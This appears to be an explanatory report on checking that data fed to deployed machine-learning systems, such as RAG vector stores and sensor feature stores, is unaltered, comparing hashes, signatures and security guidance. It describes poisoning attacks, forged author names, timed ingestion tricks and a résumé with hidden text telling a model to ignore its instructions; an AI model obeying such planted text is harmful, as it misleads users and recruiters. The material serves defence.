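# Integrity validation of data consumed by deployed machine-learning systems

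## What data does a deployed model read, and where can it be altered?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. An operator then deploys the trained model in a serving system, the software that runs it for users and feeds it data during use. Much of that data never appeared in training. A chatbot may answer from documents the serving system has just looked up, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) may work from notes it saved last week. Models that forecast equipment failures take in sensor values and figures from a database. Integrity validation means testing whether such data is unchanged since a known party vouched for it.

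*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who can alter what a model reads need not touch the model or the user's question. Poisoning means placing or altering data so that a model that reads it behaves as the attacker wants. Of the survey's 64 attack papers, 42 involve poisoning the stored material before any search takes place, but only four of its 56 defence papers address that stage. These counts reflect what researchers choose to study, not how often real attacks occur.

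### From a web page to an answer

Many chatbots that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The serving system fetches stored documents relevant to a question and adds them to the language model's prompt before the model answers.

A US taxpayer who files as single might ask a hypothetical tax-help assistant how large the standard deduction will be for 2027. (The standard deduction is the amount a taxpayer may subtract from income before tax without itemising expenses.) The right answer is $16,600, up from $16,100 for 2026, as Higham reported in *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes* (2026). GOV.UK Chat is a similar real assistant that answers from the British government's published guidance. Users had asked it more than 15,000 questions by May 2026, and tax was among the strongest topics, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches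 AI chatbot* (2026).

The data starts as a source page, which anyone with publishing rights can edit. Software then fetches the page, processes it and writes the result to a store, a step called ingestion. At GOV.UK, a publishing application sends a copy of each page through a message queue whenever an editor publishes or updates it, according to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025). A filter, meant mainly to exclude personal data, cuts more than 700,000 pages to roughly 100,000. An attacker could alter a page in the queue, and the processing code can also damage the text by itself. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, a review of an open-source support chatbot by the security firm Trail of Bits, found clean-up rules that deleted too much text. A commenter could remove everything earlier in a discussion from the ingested copy by pasting in one stock phrase.

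Next the software cuts each page into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. GOV.UK Chat instead splits pages at their headings, which yields about 700,000 chunks, and passes each one to the model with its page description and parent headings, according to the same team's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). For the tax question, a chunk that reads "$16,600 for single taxpayers" is useless without the year in the heading above it, so an attacker can make it false by changing only that heading from 2027 to 2026.

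An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. Say the deduction chunk becomes (4, 3) and a chunk about renewing a passport becomes (4, −3). The user's question goes through the same embedding model and becomes (3, 4). Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction:

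cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors, here 5 × 5. The question scores (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96 against the deduction chunk and (3×4 − 4×3)/25 = 0 against the passport chunk. A vector store, which is a database of embeddings, returns the chunks nearest to the question.

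Anyone who can write to that store can alter either the text, which is all the model reads, or the embedding, which is all the search uses. If an attacker changes $16,600 to $18,600 in the text and leaves the embedding alone, the search retrieves the chunk as before, but with the wrong figure in it. The attacker can also leave the text alone and change the embedding so that the search no longer retrieves the right chunk. The store may do little to prevent these changes. FAISS, a widely used search library, does not track who owns a document or who may write one, and *TriShieldRAG* (2026) places that responsibility on the surrounding system.

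Most systems do more than search before they assemble the prompt. GOV.UK Chat reorders its results using weights that depend on the type of document. Ask Astro, the chatbot that Trail of Bits audited, has a language model rephrase the question twice before searching, sends the results to an outside company's ranking service, and then has a language model discard results that look irrelevant. Somebody could swap or drop a chunk at each hand-over. The serving system then assembles the prompt. Ask Astro joined its chunks into one continuous text, and the auditors showed that a comment formatted like the system's own template could pass for a separate discussion, falsely attributed to an official author.

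If the figure changed anywhere along this path, the assistant would tell the taxpayer $18,600 just as fluently, possibly beside a link to the correct page. GOV.UK Chat urges its users to follow such links. A user who does would notice a change made in the store, but not one made to the page itself.

### From a sensor to a prediction

The second kind of path does not start with a document. Suppose a water company runs a model that estimates the chance that a pump's bearing will fail within 30 days. A sensor on the pump measures vibration, and a small computer on site collects the readings and sends them over a network. A program then turns them into features, the numerical inputs that the model expects, such as the average vibration over the past day. A database called a feature store keeps these features alongside data that changes more slowly, such as the hours since the last service. At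 prediction time, the serving system joins the latest reading to the stored features and passes the combined row to the model.

Data can change at each of these places. A loose mounting or a deliberate knock alters what the sensor measures. Someone on the network can replace readings in transit, a fault in the averaging program can corrupt every pump's features together, and a technician can record a service that never happened. Tampering is also harder to undo here than on the tax path, because the operator can fetch the official tax page again and compare but can't measure past vibration again.

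Innocent changes can do as much harm as attacks. If an update switches the sensor's output from millimetres to inches per second, a worrying reading of 7.62 arrives as 0.30, and the model rates a failing pump as unusually quiet. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, gives a switch from miles to kilometres as an example of drift, a non-malicious change in the statistics of incoming data. The guidance suggests that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. That is a reasonable first guess, but the guidance's own example is an exception, because a change of units alters the data abruptly.

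### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Three cryptographic tools recur in nearly every scheme for detecting changes. The simplest is the hash function, which computes a short value of fixed length from data of any length, as Dang describes it in guidelines for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A toy version starts from zero and, for each digit in turn, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the digit, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 997. It gives 366 for the figure 16600 and 128 for the altered figure 18600, so an operator who noted 366 beforehand will see the change. Because this version has only 997 possible results, an attacker could soon find a false figure that also gives 366. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have so many possible results that nobody knows a practical way to find a match.

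A bare hash doesn't protect against an attacker who can alter both the text and the stored hash, because the attacker can compute a new hash. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this by mixing in a secret key. NIST defines a MAC as a cryptographic checksum that uses a symmetric key, one shared by maker and checker, to detect both accidental and intentional changes. In the toy version, starting from a secret 42 instead of zero turns 366 into 834. School algebra is enough to break the toy, but real MACs are designed to rule that out. According to IEEE's *Message authentication*, an attacker without the key cannot forge a valid code for altered text with any practical amount of effort. Because the key is shared, anyone who can check a MAC can also make one.

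A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps, and a matching public key, which anyone may hold. In a toy example of RSA, the public key is the pair 3 and 1003, and the private key is 155. To sign the hash 366, the publisher raises it to the power 155, divides by 1003, and keeps the remainder, 15. A checker cubes 15 to get 3375, divides by 1003, and gets the remainder 366 again. The altered figure's hash, 128, does not match. Anyone can factor 1003 into 17 × 59 and work out the private key, so real RSA keys have hundreds of digits. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the data and that nobody modified it afterwards. It can also serve as evidence before a third party, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls non-repudiation. A MAC cannot serve as such evidence, because either holder of the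 shared key could have made it.

A data item's provenance is the record of where it came from and who changed it. Provenance often includes signatures, but it can also be just a line of text. In Ask Astro's discussion threads, for example, the author names were only text, and a commenter could forge one by typing it.

### Three attackers

How useful these tools are depends on who is tampering with the data. The weakest attacker considered here is the outside author, who can only publish content that the system later ingests. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, a realistic attacker of this kind can insert documents but cannot read or delete anything in the store. That still gives the attacker considerable power. Trail of Bits describes an attacker who uses several fake accounts to post a whole discussion on a forum just before Ask Astro's scheduled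 ingestion and deletes it just after. Moderators find nothing, but the chatbot keeps answering from the stored copy because Ask Astro had no process for carrying deletions over. Assistants that keep no store can also be attacked. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) extends the problem to agents that do research for a user. Hashes do not help against an outside author because the text is already false when the system first hashes it.

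A store attacker can alter data in storage or in transit but holds no signing key. In 2026, HiddenLayer's *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* disclosed one way to get this access, a flaw that let anyone who could reach a server of the vector database ChromaDB take control of it without logging in. Of the internet-exposed servers that the firm found, 73% ran versions in the affected range. Signatures work well against a store attacker, who cannot sign the false $18,600. But the attacker can still replace the 2027 chunk with last year's, which has a valid signature and gives $16,100. If the signing key is on the server that the attacker controls, the attacker can also sign false data.

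The authorised writer is an insider, or somebody in control of an insider's account, whose changes the system accepts and signs as genuine. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, runs an assistant for office staff that answers only from the department's own documents in SharePoint, a file-sharing service (HM Treasury, *HMT: HERMeS*). Anyone who can edit one of those files can in principle change an answer. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) examines a subtler case, in which the attacker controls a publisher that supplies text together with ready-made embeddings. All the text passes review and the signature is valid, but the embeddings steer the search to the wrong place. It points out that a signature ties data to a key but doesn't show that an embedding matches its text. An authorised writer cannot easily make changes without leaving a trace, provided that somebody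 else keeps the log.

| Point of change | Outside author | Store attacker | Authorised writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source page or post | Own contributions only | No, but can alter the copy in transit | Any page the account may edit |
| Ingestion code | Only through text that exploits a bug | No | Yes, with rights to the code |
| Stored chunk, heading or embedding | No | Yes, but cannot sign the result | Yes, with a valid signature |
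| Prompt | Only through text that imitates another document | Yes, by altering search results in transit | Yes, through signed content |
| Sensor reading | Only by disturbing what the sensor measures | Yes, in transit | Yes, for example by recalibrating |
| Stored feature or service record | No | Yes, but cannot sign the result | Yes, with a valid signature |

The categories are not always distinct. On a wiki that every employee can edit, the outside author and the authorised writer may be the same person. The category depends on whether the system treats the edit as an unverified document or as a statement that the organisation vouches for. An intruder who warms a temperature sensor with a lighter belongs with the outside authors, despite publishing nothing, because the intruder holds no key and touches no database.

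### How serving-time data differs from training data

Poisoned training data affects users only if its influence persists through training, which spreads it across millions or billions of parameters. Data that a deployed model reads takes effect at the next request that uses it. GOV.UK's queue delivers each edit as it happens, so a false figure could reach the public soon after someone enters it, with no retraining or new release at which a reviewer might catch it.

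Errors in retrieved documents are also quicker to fix than errors in a model's weights. Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update their system's answers as the world changed by replacing only the document index. Revising facts stored in the weights means retraining or rebuilding part of the system, according to *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026). The provenance of those facts is also hard to trace, a point that *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) makes in favour of retrieval. The Government Digital Service does not train the model behind GOV.UK Chat, but its staff can correct a faulty chunk that causes a wrong answer, provided they can identify it.

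This convenience makes the data harder to validate. A team that trains a model can freeze its dataset, hash it once and check it against that value for years, but the GOV.UK store changes daily, and nearly all of those changes are legitimate. A stored copy can also become outdated without being altered. In July 2025, a new US law raised the standard deduction for the tax year already under way, increasing it by $1,500 to $31,500 for married couples filing jointly, according to The Tax Adviser's *Annual inflation adjustments announced for tax year 2026*. An assistant that had ingested the official page that spring would have held a copy that gave the wrong amount, even though it matched its hash and signature.

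## What do security guidance and law ask for?

None of the documents discussed below plainly requires the operator of an ordinary chatbot to check that a retrieved passage is unchanged. Several come close, but they either specify other data or let the operator choose which data to check.

These documents also differ in how binding they are. In standards and legislation, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An organisation has to follow a "shall" only if a law or contract requires it to, or if it claims conformity with the document. Security agencies mostly write in the imperative ("use", "adopt"), but these instructions are also recommendations.

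### Official definitions of integrity

US law on federal information security defines integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction, which includes ensuring its authenticity. *AI Data Security*, the joint sheet of May 2025 from the NSA and its partners, uses a two-part definition from a lexicon of the US intelligence agencies. The first part is how far people can trust the data, given its origin, its history and whether it follows the rules about how it relates to other data. The second part, for data in transit, is the degree to which the data has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly by a person or NPE" (a non-person entity, such as a program).

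Data can satisfy the second part and still fail the first. Suppose an official mistypes the 2027 deduction for single taxpayers as $18,600, and the tax-help assistant copies the page exactly. The copy satisfies the second part because nothing changed in transit. It fails the first because US law sets the deduction for a married couple filing jointly at twice the single figure, and the two figures on the page break that rule. An integrity check that detects only changes would miss the official's mistake.

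### The joint sheet on data for AI systems

The NSA and its partners wrote the sheet for organisations that use AI in their daily work, particularly defence contractors, US federal agencies and owners of critical infrastructure. The sheet creates no legal duty. The agencies write that successful data management "must" ensure that nobody has tampered with data at any point in an AI system's life, but they present the steps towards that aim as recommended practices.

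The first practice clearly covers serving-time data. The agencies recommend verifying the sources of data used to train and operate AI, and logging the data's path through the system. They also recommend a signed provenance database that works as an append-only ledger, meaning that people can add entries but cannot alter or remove existing ones. For GOV.UK Chat, such a ledger might record each page's publication, its passage through the queue, the filter's decision and the resulting chunks. The agencies want to ensure that no single party can change data without detection, so the ledger is one of the few measures in the sheet that would hamper an authorised writer.

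The agencies also recommend checksums and cryptographic hashes to detect changes to data in storage or transmission. A checksum is a short value computed from the data, and the simpler kinds catch only accidental errors. The advice refers to "AI datasets" and is not limited to training, so an operator could reasonably apply it to a vector store.

The advice on signatures is narrower. The agencies recommend signing datasets used in training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and other processes "that affect model parameters". They add that original data should be signed and that whoever revises it should sign the revision. In context, this addition refers to those same datasets, though read alone it could cover an official tax page. It does not apply to a retrieved page, because retrieval does not change the model's parameters.

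The sheet's strictest rule also concerns training. After ingestion, data should go into a database that stores each lasting update as a new entry. Whoever opens the database for a training run should verify its certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to its owner. If the check fails, the agencies' advice is to "abort the training" and audit the whole database. They give no matching rule for a database that answers live queries. One possible reason is that a training run can wait for a full audit, but GOV.UK Chat would have to stop answering everyone while staff examined 700,000 chunks. An operator who wants similar protection needs a check that can reject one chunk and leave the rest in service.

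The guidance can be read more broadly, because the agencies define "data consumers" to include technical staff who use other people's data to operate AI systems, and a chatbot's operator fits that description. They advise data consumers to verify a dataset before ingesting it, keep suspicious data out of storage and sign the dataset on arrival. A signature made on arrival shows only that the data hasn't changed since the operator received it, not who wrote it. The agencies also want the security standards for training data to cover any new data or user feedback "introduced into the model". That phrase more naturally describes retraining, though a chunk in a prompt is also new data in a loose sense.

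The sheet's table of life-cycle stages supports the narrower reading. It lists "validating data integrity" under verification, which comes before deployment. Its deployment entry lists access controls, secure transmission and storage, and monitoring for anomalous behaviour, though it also names maliciously modified data as a risk at that stage. The sheet never mentions retrieval or RAG, although Lewis and colleagues had published their RAG paper five years earlier.

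Some of the agencies' advice on collecting web data for training also applies to retrieval. An attacker can make a false edit just before a site such as Wikipedia takes a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot preserves the edit even if moderators soon reverse it. The agencies recommend taking snapshots of pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to examine them. Ask Astro was vulnerable to the same attack because it ingested data on a schedule. Its operators could have varied the schedule, or held new posts for a few days before ingesting them. The agencies concede that pages crawled from the open web have no original, reviewed version to hash.

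### OWASP's entry on vector stores

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has a 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on large language models. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, one of the ten entries, directly addresses retrieval. Following the list is voluntary unless a customer writes it into a contract.

The entry advises operators to regularly "validate the integrity of the knowledge base", to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, and to keep detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It does not mention hashes or signatures, or specify how often to validate.

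"Integrity" also has a different meaning here, because OWASP wants operators to look for hidden code and poisoned content. In its example, a job applicant adds white text on a white background to a résumé, with instructions for the model to ignore its earlier instructions and recommend the candidate. A recruitment system stores the résumé, and when somebody later asks about the applicant's qualifications, the model follows the hidden instructions. OWASP recommends using text-extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content, and validating every document before adding it to the store.

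A hash would not help the recruiter, because the file was already malicious when it arrived. But a scan for hidden text would miss a store attacker's change from $16,600 to $18,600, since the false figure is visible and contains no instruction. An operator who follows the advice on hidden content therefore still needs a separate way to detect changes.

The entry's advice on access control could keep a store attacker out, but OWASP mostly intends it to stop people from reading data they shouldn't see. Three of the entry's five risks mainly concern leaks or conflicts between data sources. The entry covers poisoning more broadly than the résumé example suggests, and lists insiders and unverified data providers among the possible origins.

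OWASP has since released a 2026 edition, which ranks vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Invicti, reports that the entry ranked eighth in 2025 and that its scope has not changed. OWASP still bases the order mainly on a community vote, which it now checks against 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The one-place drop is therefore weak evidence about how often attackers tamper with vector stores. OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents, which includes an entry on poisoned memory.

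### NIST's controls and their blanks

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, from which an organisation selects the safeguards its systems need. US federal agencies must use it, and many other organisations choose to. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI. Its two use cases are a model that screens résumés and one that predicts equipment failures from sensor data, much like the water company's pump model.

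Five of the controls that NIST proposes to include bear on whether a model's data is intact:

- **SI-07** requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and to act when they find any. The water company could use it to protect the record of hours since a pump's last service.
- **SI-07(05)** makes the response automatic. The system shuts down, restarts or applies another safeguard that the organisation has chosen.
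- **SI-10** requires checks that inputs are valid, for example that a vibration reading is a number within a plausible range.
- **SI-10(05)** restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The company could reject readings from any device that it has not registered.
- **SR-04** requires a record of the provenance of systems, components and associated data, such as who entered a service record and when.

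Each control has blanks for the organisation to fill in. SI-07, for example, applies to whatever software, firmware and information the organisation specifies. The water company could list the model file and the server software, leave out the service records, and still satisfy the control. The check would then not cover a technician's false entry. An overlay could close this gap, because NIST's template has a place to recommend how the blanks should be filled in.

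NIST has not yet filled them in for these five controls, which the outline lists only by title as proposed additions. The outline assumes that an organisation has already adopted NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. That set contains SI-07 and SI-10 but not the other three, so the overlay would add an automatic response, restrictions on sources and a provenance record.

NIST wrote sample guidance for 11 other controls, and some of it concerns serving-time data. Organisations would consider limiting each service account to specific datasets, check incoming data for system commands, and use monitoring tools to look for attempts to poison the model. They would also extend their usual analysis of proposed changes to cover the data pipeline. A team that did this before updating the pump's sensor would have a good chance of noticing that the sensor's output was about to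 switch from millimetres to inches.

NIST planned to publish the first full draft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. By early December, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still had only the January outline and a concept paper from August 2025. NIST renamed the project on 20 October because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but it left its earlier documents unchanged. The volumes on generative AI and agents, which would be the natural place to cover RAG, are due after the one on predictive AI. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

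### NIST's catalogue of attacks

NIST also maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It published a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), as SP 2400-102 on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and adds an index of these attacks.

The edition that it builds on, from NIST (2025), already covered indirect prompt injection, according to the OECD's summary. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model later retrieves, such as the white text in OWASP's résumé example. A falsified deduction is different because it misleads the model without giving it an instruction.

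The taxonomy sets no requirements, but NIST builds the overlays by matching the taxonomy's attacks and mitigations to controls in SP 800-53. If tampering with stored documents has no clear entry in the taxonomy, NIST has less reason to write guidance on preventing it.

### Guidance on agents

Security agencies discuss serving-time data more explicitly in their advice on agents. In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies warn that attackers can exploit both external data sources and stored memory, and that a web search can bring hidden instructions into a prompt.

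They also advise that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". Forgeable author names like Ask Astro's are a poor basis for that trust level. It protects an agent better if the serving system assigns it from its own records and authors cannot change it through the text they submit.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend their strongest checks for instructions. They advise "cryptographic integrity checks for task definitions and constraints" and signatures on authorised commands. They also advise that an agent prove it is running the expected code. They recommend no equivalent check for retrieved documents, although a false document can mislead an agent whose instructions are genuine. Their description of data poisoning mentions only corrupted training data. The guidance describes RAG as a way to reduce invented answers and as a store of sensitive information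 that attackers may want to steal.

An appendix goes a little further and recommends that components check the integrity and freshness of messages before using them. If a vector store sends its results to an agent as a message, these checks would detect somebody on the network who changed $16,600 to $18,600 or replayed an old reply. They would miss an attacker who had replaced the 2027 chunk with last year's in the store itself, because the store would send the wrong chunk in a new, valid message.

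Other recommendations help after something has gone wrong. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that logs record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. They also recommend that agents have no write access to those logs and that a human review any request to delete them. An investigator could then find the false figure in the log and see which answers relied on it. The agencies acknowledge that the logs grow large and that much of their content is repetitive.

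The agencies recommend that, in uncertain situations, an agent stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer. This is similar to what engineers call failing closed, which means withholding data or an answer when a check fails. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would limit the damage from a falsified document but would not help detect one.

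### European law and standards

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these documents that is legislation written specifically for AI, and regulators can fine companies that breach it. Its strictest technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the water supply and software for screening job applicants. NIST's résumé screener would normally count as high-risk, as would the pump model if the water company used it as a safety component, but a tax-help chatbot ordinarily would not.

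The Act calls serving-time data "input data", which it defines as data that is provided to an AI system or acquired directly by it, and from which the system produces its output. This definition covers both retrieved chunks and sensor readings. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that the organisation controls that data. This is closer to a relevance check than to an integrity check. For example, a pump's service record is relevant to predicting whether that pump will fail, even if the record has been falsified.

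Article 15 comes closer to requiring protection against tampering. Under it, high-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. That description fits a store attacker who edits a service record so that the model rates a failing pump as sound. It fits an authorised writer less well, because an employee with permission to edit the record may not count as unauthorised or as a third party.

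The article then lists attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate", including manipulation of training data, manipulation of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The list does not name altered stored data. A regulator could treat an altered record as an input designed to cause an error, although that phrase usually refers to inputs crafted to exploit a weakness in the model itself. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so the provider (the company that develops the system) largely decides whether to use hashes, signatures or something else.

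When the Act became law in 2024, these duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Operators can find the date that applies to them in the Act's current consolidated text.

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Adoption is voluntary, but a company that claims conformity must meet the standard's "shall" clauses. The standard is based on a code of practice that the UK government published in 2025. Under that code, developers and operators shall check and sanitise data and inputs when they design a model and when they revise it in response to feedback. Operators shall also log system and user actions. The code recommends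 that developers publish cryptographic hashes for model components that they release to others. Recipients can use these hashes to verify a downloaded model, but the recommendation doesn't cover documents that the model later retrieves.

### The documents compared

| Document | Force | Does it name serving-time data? | Check asked for | What the operator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint data sheet (NSA and partners) | Recommendations | Data for "operating" AI, but not retrieval | Provenance ledger and hashes; signatures for data that affects model parameters | Whether to sign retrieved documents, and what to do when a live check fails |
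| Vector and embedding entry (OWASP) | Voluntary | Yes, RAG stores and embeddings | Audits for hidden or poisoned content, trusted sources, unalterable retrieval logs | How to detect changes, and how often to audit |
| Predictive AI overlay (NIST) | None yet; federal agencies must use the underlying catalogue | Yes, sensor data and résumés in its use cases | Integrity, input and provenance controls, so far by title only | Which data each control covers, and the response to a violation |
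| Draft attack taxonomy (Hamin and colleagues) | None | It covers attacks on agents | None; it classifies attacks and mitigations | Which mitigations to use |
| Agent guidance (ASD's ACSC and partners) | Recommendations | Yes, external data, memory and RAG | Source checks and retrieval logs; cryptographic checks for tasks, commands and messages | How to verify the retrieved documents themselves |
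| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems once the duties apply | Yes, as "input data" | Resilience against third parties; relevant and representative input data | Which technical measures suit the risk (mostly the provider's choice) |
| ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code behind it | Voluntary; "shall" applies to claims of conformity | Inputs in general | Checks on data and inputs, and logs of system and user actions | Whether to check each document at the moment of use |

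## How does an integrity check differ from a relevance check?

A relevance check and an integrity check take different inputs. If q is the user's question, d a stored text and r a trusted record that somebody made earlier, they can be written as two functions:

relevance(q, d) → a score

integrity(d, r) → yes or no

The cosine similarity that a vector store computes is a relevance check, so it depends on the question. The deduction chunk scored 0.96 against the tax question, but the same unaltered chunk would score much lower against a question about passports. An integrity check tests the chunk against the record r, which might be a hash, a message authentication code or a signature. The result doesn't depend on the question, so the operator can run the check before any question arrives.

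Relevance also comes in degrees, so a chunk that matches slightly less well may still be useful, whereas an integrity check fails whether one digit has changed or the whole text has been rewritten. A relevance check works on any text, including one that a stranger posted a second ago. An integrity check needs r, so it has no result for a text that nobody vouched for beforehand. The operator has to decide in advance what the serving system does with such a text.

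For the question about the 2027 standard deduction, the two checks divide stored texts as follows:

| | Intact | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant** | The official 2027 chunk, with $16,600 | The same chunk, with $18,600 |
| **Not relevant** | The passport-renewal page as published | The passport-renewal page with a false fee |

A relevance check separates the rows, and an integrity check separates the columns. A serving system that checks only relevance passes both texts in the top row to the model. The altered passport page does not harm this taxpayer, but it will mislead the next person who asks what a passport costs.

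### Truth, freshness and format

A text can pass both checks and still give a wrong answer. For example, a July 2025 law raised the US standard deduction for that year. The US tax authority, the IRS (2024), had announced $15,000 for single taxpayers, but the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions* now gives $15,750. The old announcement is still online, under a notice that it may not reflect current law. If the ingestion code keeps only the body text and drops the notice, the model receives an official figure that is $750 too low.

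An operator needs a freshness check to catch this, which means comparing the version or date of a text with the latest one. A format check compares the text with a rule, for example that an amount consists of a dollar sign and digits. A truth check compares the claim with the world or, in practice, with the best source available. The table shows how a chunk about the 2025 deduction would fare in three situations.

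| Check | Spring 2025: a store attacker writes $15,500 | Spring 2025: an authorised writer publishes and signs $15,500 | August 2025: nobody has touched the $15,000 chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Format | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Freshness | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Integrity | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Truth | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The taxpayer cares about the bottom row, but software cannot work that row out from the chunk and its record alone.

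### Changing $15,000 to $15,500

The toy numbers from earlier show why the two checks can give different results. Suppose the chunk with $15,000 has the embedding (4, 3), the question has (3, 4), and changing the amount to $15,500 moves the chunk's embedding to (4.3, 3). The old and new embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.999. The chunk's score against the question falls from 0.96 to 0.95, which is far above the passport chunk's 0, so the search still returns it.

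The toy hash, by contrast, gives 701 for 15000 and 521 for 15500, so an operator who stored 701 where the attacker cannot change it will see the mismatch.

An authorised writer can remove the mismatch by signing the new hash. With the toy private key from earlier, the signature is 556. A checker applies the public key to 556 and gets 521, which matches the page's hash. The check has worked correctly, because somebody with the right key did vouch for $15,500. An operator who still has the old record can see that the page has changed, but not whether the change was a correction or a fraud.

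### How little an embedding moves

The same change of $500 appears in the tests of RAGShield, a defence designed in 2026 for government chatbots. Its developer ran 174 pairs of texts, each an original and a version with a manipulated claim, through two embedding models. The mean similarity within a pair was about 0.998 to 0.999, and the usual alarm thresholds caught almost none of the changes. Larger errors were not necessarily easier to detect. Changing a deduction by $50,000 gave a similarity of 0.9998, which is higher than the average.

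Lowering the tolerance would not help much, because an alarm that goes off at 0.9998 would probably also go off when an editor fixes a comma.

RAGShield's developer also offers a proof that every defence based on embeddings shares this blind spot. In a simple case, the model averages one vector per token (a word or part of one). If each vector has length 1 and the passage has 200 tokens, replacing one token moves the average by at most 2/200 = 0.01. If the average has length 0.5, the angle between the old and new embeddings has a sine of at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so their cosine similarity is at least √(1 − 0.02²) = 0.9998.

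The proof assumes that the other tokens' vectors don't change. But in modern embedding models each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so one new digit can shift all 200. The 174 pairs suggest that the shift is usually small, but they were tested on only two models and don't prove that this holds for every model.

The work's headline figure, a mean "sensitivity gap" of 1,459, is even weaker evidence. It compares the size of the change in the claim with the size of the change in the embedding, so it depends on the unit of money. Measuring the same edits in cents would produce a different gap, although neither the embeddings nor the taxpayers' losses would have changed. The similarities are better evidence because they don't depend on the unit.

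Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness by a different route in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other 5%. They measured how often the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's than the wrong answer's was. Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing numbers, the average was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did best on numbers such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit integers, which are more like the sums of money in tax guidance.

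Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, gave models the start of a factual text and four possible next sentences, one true and three with a small error. Retrievers, the embedding models that do the searching, typically chose the true sentence 25–35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models those retrievers were built from scored 60–70%, with each model's choice taken to be the sentence it assigned the highest probability. Training for search had apparently removed much of the models' ability to tell true sentences from false ones.

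In a follow-up test, Wu and colleagues added 996 sentences from other questions to the four candidates, and the best retriever's score fell from 33.3% to 26.6%, which they attribute to sensitivity to the number of distractors. Guessing among 1,000 sentences would give only 0.1%, however, so the retriever must have ruled out most of the unrelated ones. It was good at judging relevance, since it found sentences on the right topic, but poor at judging accuracy, which required choosing between near-copies.

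### Comparing the figures themselves

RAGShield leaves embeddings out of its integrity check. It searches each passage for dollar amounts and percentages, then makes two passes over the surrounding text to link each value to what it describes, such as the standard deduction for single taxpayers. It stores the results in a register that lists which sources give which value. A separate component flags any value that changes outside the government's known update schedule.

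When a user asks a question, the software looks up every figure from the retrieved passages in the register. If the register marks a figure as disputed or suspicious, the software replaces the passage containing it with one from the most trusted source that gives the agreed value. The developer says this adds a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

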